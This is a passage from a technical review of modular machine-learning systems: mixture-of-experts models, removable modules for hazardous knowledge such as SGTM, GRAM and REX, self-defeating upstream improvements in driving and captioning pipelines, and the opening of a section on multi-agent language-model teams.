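| Test suite | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
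|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO was behind on the same four suites in the shorter run, so the gap is probably real, but it is small, averaging 1.0 point in the longer run and 0.7 in the shorter one. Losing 1 point to avoid losing 10 is worthwhile for someone who needs to run a quarter of a model, but someone who will always run the whole model gets a slightly worse one.

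One reason to want modules is that a part can be improved separately and then returned to the whole. Wang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a subset of 32 experts and putting it back in place of the originals. The full model improved but did worse than the fine-tuned subset alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to experts outside the subset, which had not been fine-tuned. If so, an improved module also needs a router that uses it properly.

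They also suggest that operators could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content. Their subset tests do not establish that this would work, because even when a mathematics subset runs well alone, the other experts may still be able to do mathematics.

### Experts trained apart and joined later

EMO's groups emerge during training, so researchers can't decide in advance which experts will handle code. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues chose the subjects themselves. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, a dense model, separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The copies don't exchange information during this stage, which avoids much of the communication between processors that slows down large training runs.

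Training the copies separately made them better at their own subjects but worse at others. The mathematics copy's score on GSM8K rose from 14.7 to 39.5, while its score on a trivia test fell from 58.5 to 37.1. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then joined the copies into one MoE model. In each layer, the feedforward networks of the three copies and the original model became four experts. They averaged all the other parameters, including those in the attention layers. They then added a new router and trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens from all the subjects.

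The joined model averaged 47.9 over five areas of ability. A dense model trained on the same data averaged 44.5, and a system that kept the specialists separate and combined their predictions averaged 43.4. The next-best model was an MoE that started from four identical copies and was trained jointly throughout. It averaged 47.3 and used slightly more compute. So training the experts separately did not reduce accuracy, as long as joint training followed.

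This last stage mostly taught the router and the averaged layers how to work with the experts. Freezing the experts during a shorter version of it barely changed the results, which suggests that the experts already had the knowledge they needed. But their original subjects became a poor guide to what they did. Without load balancing, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, it used the code expert most for both code and mathematics. Removing that expert to get rid of programming skills would probably damage the model's arithmetic.

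Joint training also requires someone to have all the data. A hospital or a newspaper might be willing to contribute to a model but unable to share its documents. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes the joint stage. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner builds a small MoE model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward networks. The owner trains one expert on private data and keeps the other expert and the attention layers frozen. Every private expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, which makes the private experts easier to combine later.

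Each owner also separately builds part of the router, a row of numbers for its own expert. The row starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents, which summarises their content. The owner adjusts it during training, while the public expert's row stays frozen. An engineer joins the experts by stacking their rows into one table, and can remove an owner's contribution by deleting its expert and row.

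In this scheme, each private expert is trained only to determine when it should run instead of the public expert. No training step compares the mathematics expert with the code expert, so both may score highly on the same token, with no basis for choosing between them. Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting a small amount from every private expert's score, so that it runs only if it outscores the public expert by a margin. They can also tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones.

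To see how much each step contributed, they combined the public expert with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, and averaged the results over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Private experts trained without the frozen public expert | 38.8 |
| Separate models with combined predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
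| Standard MoE trained on all the data, about twice the compute | 51.5 |
| Standard MoE trained on half the data, same compute | 46.3 |

The frozen public expert clearly matters, since leaving it out removed most of the gain. Compared with a standard MoE that had access to everything, FlexOlmo did slightly better for the same compute and 3.7 points worse for the same data. With all seven private datasets, its average on a wider set of tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. (The paper's headline figure is a 41% improvement, but these two sets of averages give about 30% and 24%.)

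Removing the news expert made FlexOlmo worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. This is better evidence of separation than most ablations, because no other expert and no shared layer had trained on the news owner's documents. But removing the expert guarantees only the removal of those particular documents. The model keeps whatever it learned from public web pages, which may report the same events.

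Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, it reproduced what came next almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the dataset. They recommend extra privacy protection during training for owners with sensitive data. The model also takes more computation to run than the public model, because it uses 20 billion parameters for each token and the public model has 7 billion.

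### Experts with assigned roles

FlexOlmo's experts correspond to collections of documents. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each layer of an existing language model into four experts based on mental abilities: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. The division is modelled on networks in the human brain.

AlKhamissi and colleagues first trained the experts on a small set of examples chosen to suit each role. They then froze the model and trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained everything end to end on a much larger set of instructions and answers. The experts largely kept their roles through this last stage, which could have erased them. Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. The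 full model did about as well as comparable models or better.

Mittal and colleagues concluded from small networks that modules need an extra push to specialise. These results suggest that a fairly small push at the start can have a lasting effect, at least in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The separation was incomplete, though. On broader exams, some groups of questions depended on several experts. Removing the language expert hurt performance everywhere, so that expert is essential but not specific to one kind of task. In an earlier version of the work, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a test from neuroscience to look for units involved in reasoning about other people's thoughts. They found none in the social expert, and thought this was probably because the test used too few examples.

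### Choosing which parameters learn from which text

FlexOlmo keeps one owner's data away from the other experts by training each expert in a different place. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) describes a method that can achieve a similar separation within a single training run. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the error signal by a mask that depends on the example, so that each type of text changes only a chosen region of the network. A mask value of 1 lets the correction through, and 0 blocks it.

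Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that they call selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It applies the mask directly to the parameters:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is one parameter, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and $m_j(x)$ is the mask. When $m_j(x)$ is 0, the parameter still contributes to the prediction on $x$ but doesn't change. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for knowledge of biology so that it could be removed, and they treated three types of text differently.

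| Type of text | Reserved part during prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | The reserved part only |
| Labelled as not biology | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All of them |

After training, they set the reserved part to zero. The rest of the model should keep working, because it was trained without the reserved part on text labelled as non-biology.

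A simpler way to produce a model without biology knowledge is to leave biology articles out of the training data. But labels are imperfect, and an article about medicine or farming may contain a lot of biology without being labelled as biology. Gradient routing can partly compensate for missing labels, because once the labelled articles have made the reserved part good at biology, training on unlabelled biology text also tends to change that part most. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*.

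Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a small model that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the removable subject. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the rest of the network predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. That share fell as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is an easy case because it has so many words that English lacks.

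In a harder test on Wikipedia, they trained a model with 254 million parameters and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units in each layer for biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter left out biology articles, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. On related subjects such as medicine, it did better than the strict filter but worse than the weak one. Its general knowledge was slightly worse than an ordinary model's, about equivalent to training the ordinary model with 5% less compute.

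Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology text to see how quickly the knowledge returned. SGTM and the strict filter each needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the ordinary model, and the weak filter needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to unwanted text, needed only 13 million. Some of SGTM's resistance may come from slightly worse overall performance, since its advantage over the weak filter disappeared late in fine-tuning when the researchers compared models with similar general performance.

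### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. In their method, GRAM, each layer has a large core network that always runs, plus a small module for each restricted subject. If $S$ is the set of modules that an operator has switched on, the layer computes

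$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \in S} E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

In GRAM, a label on the training text determines which module runs, and there is no learned router. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Updating the core more often makes the full model better at virology, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when an operator switches the module off.

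Roland and colleagues used GRAM to train an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In a single training run, GRAM came close to matching five models trained separately on filtered data, each for a different group of users, and used about a fifth of the training compute. The modules also worked well together, so the four of them can provide 16 combinations of abilities.

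They report results as a *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. When labels were missing from half the data, filtered models had a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, because they had learned those subjects from the unlabelled text. GRAM's ratio was 0.60. This does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology, since a model can predict much of a virology paper just by being good at English.

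With complete labels, however, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a core model without the restricted subjects, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each subject. GRAM coped better with missing labels than this method did, and its modules interfered less with one another when several were on.

Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

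GRAM and SGTM require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable experts in existing MoE models. Their method, REX, first counts how often each expert runs on hazardous text and on ordinary text. In each layer, it then copies the eight experts whose rate on hazardous text most exceeds their rate on ordinary text. An expert that runs on 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of ordinary ones would rank above one that runs on 30% and 28%.

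Training then separates the copied experts from the originals. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while ordinary text updates only the originals, with the copies switched off. Two extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the copies and ordinary tokens away from them. The originals gradually lose some of their hazardous knowledge because nothing in the training maintains it.

The results below are for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, on a test of hazardous biology and on MMLU. Random guessing on the biology test gives 25%.

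| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| With the new experts | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Without the new experts | 32.4 | 77.2 |

Jin and colleagues report a drop in general ability of less than 3 points, which is the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the original model, the drop is 5.2 points. Most of the drop was in subjects close to the one they wanted to remove. Across the three models, questions on biology and health made up 15% of the exam but 57% to 75% of the drop.

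In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the hazardous biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The effect was still selective, since deleting the same number of random original experts left the score at about 79%. To remove the remaining knowledge, Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the rest of the model, and the score fell to 29.6%. Putting the new experts back raised it to 61.9%. So before RMU, the new experts and the rest of the model each held enough knowledge to answer many of the questions, much like the model with two copies of its knowledge of viruses.

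Selectivity also varied between models. In Gemma 4, removing the cybersecurity experts lowered the hazardous cybersecurity and school mathematics scores by 9.5 points each. After further training, the drop in mathematics was only 2.2 points.

In Jin and colleagues' most impressive result, fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions raised its score on hazardous biology only from 32.4% to 42.8%. In a model treated with RMU alone, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Intern-S2's score rose more under REX than Qwen3.5's did, from 29.6% to 55.0%. But the researchers put the removable experts back before this fine-tuning and took them out again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The comparison is useful to a developer who wants to keep improving a model before releasing it, but it doesn't show what would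 happen if someone with only the released version fine-tuned it.

### Comparing the methods

Nearly all of this training uses the same objective, which is to predict text. The modules specialise because they learn from different text, so there is no need to design a separate objective for each one. A person or an algorithm still has to decide how to group the text.

| Method | Who draws the boundary | What trains each module | Standalone use | Main cost |
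|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | The router, using document boundaries | Prediction of all text, end to end, with a shared pool for each document | A subset of experts runs with the shared layers | About 1 point on average for the full model |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Designers, by choosing datasets | Prediction of one subject, then joint training on all of them | Each specialist runs alone before joining | A joint stage that needs all the data |
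| FlexOlmo | Data owners | Prediction of private text beside a frozen public expert | Any set of private experts runs with the public model | 3.7 points against a standard MoE with the same data, and more computation per token |
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | Designers, by naming four roles | Examples of each role, then joint training | Researchers tested the removal of single experts | A curated set of examples |
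| SGTM | Labels on documents | Prediction, with biology text updating only the reserved part | The model runs without the reserved part | About 5% of training compute |
| GRAM | Labels on documents | Prediction, with restricted text updating its own module and sometimes the core | The core runs with any set of modules | Extra parameters and a more complicated training process |
| REX | Developers, by choosing hazardous text | Prediction, with hazardous text updating only the new experts | The model runs without the new experts, after cleaning | 5.2 points of MMLU in Qwen3.5 when removing biology |

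The figures in the last column come from models of very different sizes, measured against different baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Shi and colleagues made one direct comparison, between FlexOlmo and a version of Branch-Train-MiX whose joint training stage could use only public data. FlexOlmo averaged 46.7 without router tuning, and Branch-Train-MiX averaged 40.0. Using only public data prevents Branch-Train-MiX from learning to coordinate its experts on their own subjects, so the result favours FlexOlmo only where owners cannot pool their data.

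## Systems of separately trained models, in experiments and in use

The designers of EMO, GRAM and similar models control the whole training run, so they can plan how the modules will fit together. Many other systems combine models that different teams train at different times, without such a plan. Each team replaces its own model whenever it has a better one, which raises the question of whether improving one model can make the whole system worse.

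### Self-defeating improvements

Wu and colleagues describe a system as a network of models in which some use the output of others. If model $w$ uses the output of model $v$, then $v$ is *upstream* of $w$ and $w$ is *downstream* of $v$. Suppose a team replaces $v$ with $v'$, which does at least as well on $v$'s own test, and then retrains every downstream model to get used to the change. The improvement is *self-defeating* if some downstream model still gets worse:

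$$\ell_v(v') \leq \ell_v(v) \quad \text{but} \quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on each model's own test, and $w'$ is the retrained version of $w$. A downstream model that has adapted to certain mistakes will often do worse when those mistakes disappear, but retraining usually fixes that. The definition therefore counts an improvement as self-defeating only if the harm remains after retraining.

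To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues compare the trained model $w$ with three better ones. The best possible model for the task is $w^*$. The best model that has to work from $v$'s output is $w^\dagger$, and the best one of the type the engineers chose, such as a straight-line classifier, is $w^\dagger_H$. The gap between the system and the ideal then splits into three parts:

$$\ell_w(w \circ v) - \ell_w(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell_w(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger_H \circ v) - \ell_w(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell_w(w \circ v) - \ell_w(w^\dagger_H \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

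Suppose the ideal model gets 2% of cases wrong, the best model that works from $v$'s output gets 6% wrong, the best such model of the chosen type gets 9% wrong, and the trained model gets 10% wrong. The upstream error is then 4 points, the approximation error 3 and the estimation error 1. A better upstream model might cut the upstream error to 3 points but present the information in a form that the chosen type of model handles badly, raising the approximation error to 6. If the estimation error stays the same, the system now gets 12% of cases wrong, even though its upstream model supplies more useful information.

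Upstream error rises when the new output contains less of the information the downstream model needs. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs might improve by giving all dogs nearly identical features. A second model that uses those features to identify breeds would then have little information to distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues illustrate approximation error with an upstream model that predicts a point on a plane for each example and a downstream model that separates two classes of points with a straight line. Improving the upstream model moves the points closer to the truth, but no straight line then separates the classes as well as before. Estimation error rises when the downstream model could in principle use the better output but has too little data to learn how. In their illustration, the downstream model has only six labelled examples, and the improved points require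 a more complicated boundary.

### Better depth and worse detection

In the two-camera driving system, the depth estimator can improve on its own test while its upstream error rises, because the error in metres caused by a given disparity error in pixels grows with the square of the distance. With a camera constant of 400, a small disparity error of $\delta$ pixels at a distance of $z$ metres moves the estimate by about $z^2\delta/400$ metres.

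Suppose an old model underestimates the disparity by 1.2 pixels at 10 metres and by 0.5 pixels at 50 metres, while a new one is off by 0.7 pixels at both. The average disparity error falls from 0.85 to 0.7 pixels, but the average distance error rises from 1.8 to 2.5 metres.

Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern on KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes. They trained one depth model to minimise errors in metres and another to minimise errors in pixels, then tested both in pixels. On average error, the second model did better, with 1.21 pixels against 1.28 for the first. All of the gain came from points within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres, it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

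They then retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each depth model. The scores below are average precision, out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | First depth model | Improved depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
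| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The car detectors probably got worse because most cars in the scenes are fairly far away, where the new depth model is less accurate. The drops are only about one point, but they appear for both detectors, and also when Wu and colleagues scored the detections from a bird's-eye view.

The large drop for pedestrians needs another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model is better. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians further away, whose shapes were now noisier. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like, so they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. The better depth model then raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's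 from 44.10 to 46.14.

This supports their explanation, but Point-RCNN still ended slightly below its original score. Training on fewer pedestrians had lowered that score from 34.42 to 30.53 with the first depth model, and the improved model did not fully make up the loss. Only Frustum PointNet clearly gained from the two changes together.

Perfect depth raised every score by 19 to 28 points, so more accurate depth is not harmful in itself. The harm comes from partial improvements that reduce some errors and increase others. It also depends on the choice of test, since an engineer who scored the two depth models in metres might well have kept the first.

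### Correcting one part of a captioning system

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs using three separately trained models. A detector picks words that seem to fit the image from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model turns these words into 500 likely sentences without seeing the image. A ranker then compares the sentences with the image and picks one.

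The researchers paid online workers to correct each model's output, then passed the corrected output to the next model. This simulates a nearly perfect component at low cost, without building a better model. Other workers then judged the captions. The most expensive experiment, on 1,000 images, cost $1,850.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1 |
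| Detector, objects only | 69.1 |
| Detector, both | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Ranker | 73.6 |
| All three models | 86.9 |

In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When workers corrected the list, the system produced a worse caption, about a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses.

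This is much less evident in the overall figures. Correcting activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 images. Correcting the three models separately produced gains totalling 27.5 points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. So on average the models behaved almost as if they were independent, although some captions got worse. These captions also don't meet Wu and colleagues' definition, because nobody retrained the language model on corrected lists.

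The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best component to fix first, but correcting the ranker helped most. It was also hard to assign blame for individual errors. In one case, the system described a blender on top of a cake. The detector had listed a blender that wasn't there, but with a low score of 0.57. The language model had then written an odd sentence, and the ranker had chosen it despite the low score.

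*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts this with a program that calculates taxes. Tax rules determine what each part of the program should output for any input. If the final figure is wrong, an engineer can check the parts one at a time, and correcting one can expose an older mistake elsewhere but should never create a new one. People use machine learning to write sentences from a list of words because they cannot write down such a rule for which sentences the language model should produce.

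### Technical debt

The most influential account of these problems in working systems is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They argue that learned systems easily build up *technical debt*, a software engineering term for the extra work a team faces later because it skipped work to move quickly. They say this happens because the models depend on each other through data, and ordinary software tools don't detect such dependencies.

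"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this problem *entanglement* and summarises it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything." If one input to a model changes, training may change how the model uses all its other inputs. Combining several models into an ensemble can help, but it often works because the models make different mistakes, so the system comes to depend on those differences.

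Suppose three models vote on 100 cases, and each gets a different ten wrong. At least two models are right in every case, so the majority is always right. The first model is then improved so that it gets only five cases wrong, but the second model also gets those five wrong. The first model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Wu and colleagues give a similar example in which an improved model duplicates another one, and the downstream model loses the extra information that the old version supplied. They think this could happen with models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement and whether they will buy the product, since nobody can buy without clicking first.

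A *correction cascade* starts when a team trains a model to adjust the output of an existing model for a slightly different problem. Suppose a model predicts car journey times and is always 5 minutes too low in the city centre. Vans take 7 minutes longer than cars there, so a second team's model for vans learns to add 12 minutes. If the first team then corrects its model, van predictions there become 5 minutes too high until the second team retrains. If a third model adjusts the second, the correction disrupts the third as well. Sculley and colleagues warn of an *improvement deadlock*, in which making any single model more accurate harms the system.

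*Undeclared consumers* are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, another team might read the journey times from a log file. Because the owners are unaware of this hidden coupling, they cannot test how a change to the model would affect the other team's system.

Models can also affect each other without exchanging data directly. If one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving the first changes what people click on, and those clicks become training data for the second.

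All of this comes from Google's experience of running such systems. Sculley and colleagues do not measure how common the problems are or what they cost, and they acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric. Wu and colleagues' experiment complements this evidence by measuring one such failure under controlled conditions.

### Separate models in Baidu's Apollo

Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) read the code of version 5.0 for *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* and found 28 learned models. These models recognise traffic lights, find lanes, detect obstacles and predict how other road users will move.

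The models depend on each other. One model finds traffic lights in the camera image and passes each one to one of three others, depending on whether the light is horizontal, vertical or square. The lane models' output helps calibrate the camera, and that calibration affects where the system places obstacles. The models that predict vehicle movements combine obstacle histories with lane positions. Some of these models and the search for traffic lights also use a detailed map, so an outdated map could cause errors in several places at once.

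Ordinary code connects the models and corrects some of their mistakes. For instance, if the system fails to recognise the colour of a traffic light that it recognised clearly a moment ago, the code can reuse the earlier reading. The code also contains many fixed thresholds. For example, a light counts as red, yellow or green only if the model gives that colour a probability above 0.5, and otherwise counts as unknown.

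With these thresholds, improving a model can make the system perform worse. Suppose a new traffic light model picks the right colour more often but assigns lower probabilities, so that a typical green light gets 0.45 instead of 0.55. Green is still the most likely colour, but the system now reports the light as unknown. Sculley and colleagues warn that such thresholds, which engineers often set by hand, can become invalid when a model changes.

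Peng and colleagues also found that Apollo's automatic tests ran 21.5% of the lines of code and 13.3% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take. The perception code had better coverage because Apollo's developers had deliberately tested it more. With low coverage, many interactions between the models and the code could change without a test failing, though this doesn't mean that the system drives badly.

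Baidu kept this general design for several years. The review *Moving Forward* (2024) still uses Apollo, by then at version 9.0, as its example of a typical modular system.

### Joint training in driving research

Researchers had meanwhile begun to connect similar modules inside one network and train them together. The best-known example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*. Its modules track objects, map the road, forecast movements, predict which areas other road users will occupy, and plan a path. They mainly exchange lists of learned numbers instead of finished results such as boxes around objects. Each module still has its own training labels, but the planning error also passes back through the others.

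Hu and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, to train versions of the system with different modules. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something, and the last column is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

| Version | Collision rate (%) | Distance from human path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 0.773 | 1.131 |
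| All tasks on shared features, with separate output layers | 0.941 | 1.154 |
| Connected modules, without the occupancy module | 0.717 | 1.014 |
| All modules connected | 0.430 | 1.004 |

The version with separate output layers, trained on all the tasks together, had more collisions than the planner alone. Training on all the tasks helped only when the modules could use one another's results.

Some of the fall from 0.717% to 0.430% also has little to do with joint training. At run time, a hand-written procedure moves the planned path away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In a separate test, adding this procedure cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%. So part of UniAD's advantage comes from a readable intermediate result that ordinary code can use, a benefit usually cited in favour of traditional modules.

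Some of UniAD's modules did worse than specialised ones. It scored 0.359 for tracking, against 0.378 for a dedicated tracker. For finding the drivable area it scored 69.1, against 77.5 for an earlier perception model, though it was better at finding lanes. Hu and colleagues accept this trade-off because they wanted perception to serve planning.

In some reported cases, the tracker missed an object but the planned path was still reasonable. The planner can draw on the shared image features directly, so it doesn't rely only on the list of tracked objects. This makes the system more robust, but it also means an engineer reading the list cannot be sure what the plan was based on.

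None of these versions is a pipeline of separately trained models like Apollo's, so the experiment does not directly compare joint and separate training. The tests also replay recorded drives, so the car's plan never changes what happens next and a small error cannot grow into a large one. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions affect the scene. According to *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024), tests on recorded nuScenes drives were the usual way to evaluate such planners.

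Later work casts doubt on whether planners need all these modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a planner that drops much of the modular perception and the human labels it requires. Its collision rate at a three-second horizon was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. It also did much better than VAD, another end-to-end planner, in a closed-loop simulation.

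*AutoE2E* (2026) describes a planner that also drops most of the intermediate tasks. Its error three seconds ahead was about a fifth of UniAD's, but according to the paper this is not a fair comparison. AutoE2E had trained on the dataset and UniAD had not, so the gap mostly reflects UniAD's unfamiliarity with the data.

Improving the shared part of a joint system can help every module at once. *Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving* (2023) added a pre-training stage to UniAD, and detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning all improved. Self-defeating improvements are therefore a risk, but not the usual result, of improving an upstream model. Joint training still leaves some sources of downstream error. Guan and colleagues cite work showing that a planning module with too little capacity can limit how well the whole system drives, which is much like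 Wu and colleagues' approximation error.

### Developers' own accounts

Companies have described similar changes in their deployed driving systems, but they rarely support these claims with controlled comparisons. Waymo (2026) says its system combines fast processing of sensor data for immediate control with a slower vision-language model that reasons about unusual situations.

Waymo built a research model of the slower kind, EMMA. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes how EMMA takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements, and outputs the points that the car should drive through. Understanding AI reports that EMMA handled complex situations better than a traditional modular system, but that models of this kind can take an unpredictable time to respond, misjudge where objects are, or report objects that don't exist. Waymo therefore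 runs two networks side by side, so that each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

Waymo also says that the model that drives, the simulator that tests it and the critic that judges its driving all build on the same model. Waymo presents this as a strength because an improvement to the shared model can benefit all three. But it could also make them fail on the same cases, as the voting models do. If the shared model tends to miss a certain kind of obstacle, the driver might hit it and the critic might not flag the mistake. This is partly why Waymo's separate safety layer matters. Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?* reports that this layer is independent of the driving software and also checks for collision risk.

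Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company doubts single end-to-end systems because even the best models still hallucinate. This is a claim about competitors, not a measured result. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo described its architecture after several incidents in which its cars killed pets, and calls the account an attempt to build trust.

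Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. This is a measured result for the whole system, so it cannot show how much of Waymo's safety comes from joint training and how much from the safety layer.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to keep the interface between models stable. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving each system that uses a model's output a frozen version of that output until engineers have tested the new one. They also suggest restricting access, so that nobody can use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Frozen versions go out of date, and someone has to maintain each one. In the driving example, the detectors could have kept the old depth model while other parts of the car used the new one, but the car would have to run both depth models.

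Wu and colleagues propose limiting how much a model's output can change. One way, which they suggest for future research but did not test, is to calibrate the model so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This would help with Apollo's thresholds, because a probability of 0.5 would mean the same thing before and after an update. It would not help the three voting models, because the improved model could report 95% confidence on every case, be right on 95% of them, and still make its five mistakes on cases that another voting model gets wrong.

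Testing the whole system is the most direct safeguard, and Kästner and colleagues consider it essential even for ordinary software, but the number of combinations makes it difficult. Nushi and colleagues' five types of correction can be combined in 32 ways, and Apollo's 28 models form 378 pairs. People also can't correct outputs by hand if they can't read them, as with the learned numbers that UniAD's modules exchange. Engineers can only test the consumers of a model's output that they know about.

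Engineers cannot foresee every conflict, so Kästner and colleagues also recommend setting a general rule in advance for resolving them. If several parts of a car suggest different speeds, for example, the car can always choose the lowest. But each type of system needs a suitable rule, and a captioning system has no obvious equivalent of the lowest speed.

Joint training deals with the mismatch between objectives more directly, since the depth model would learn which errors matter to the detectors. However, it can reward leakage, and it makes the modules harder to replace one at a time. It can also be difficult. Hu and colleagues found UniAD's training more stable when they trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data before training everything together for another 20. They also say that coordinating so many tasks takes a great deal of computing power. Where joint training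 is impractical, engineers need a substitute, such as the learned local rewards in Optimas.

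## Language-model agents as independent workers, peers or subordinates

A language-model *agent* works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Several agents can share a task by sending each other text, which makes the team a modular system with interfaces people can read. Designers can rearrange the team without retraining by changing the instructions and message routes, so flat and hierarchical arrangements are easier to compare here than in driving systems. But error signals cannot pass back through text messages, so designers need another way to give each agent an objective that serves the whole team.

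### Four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- **Independent workers.** Each agent works alone, and a program pools the answers. In this study it only joined them together, without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Peers.** Every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds of debate, and they settle on an answer by consensus.
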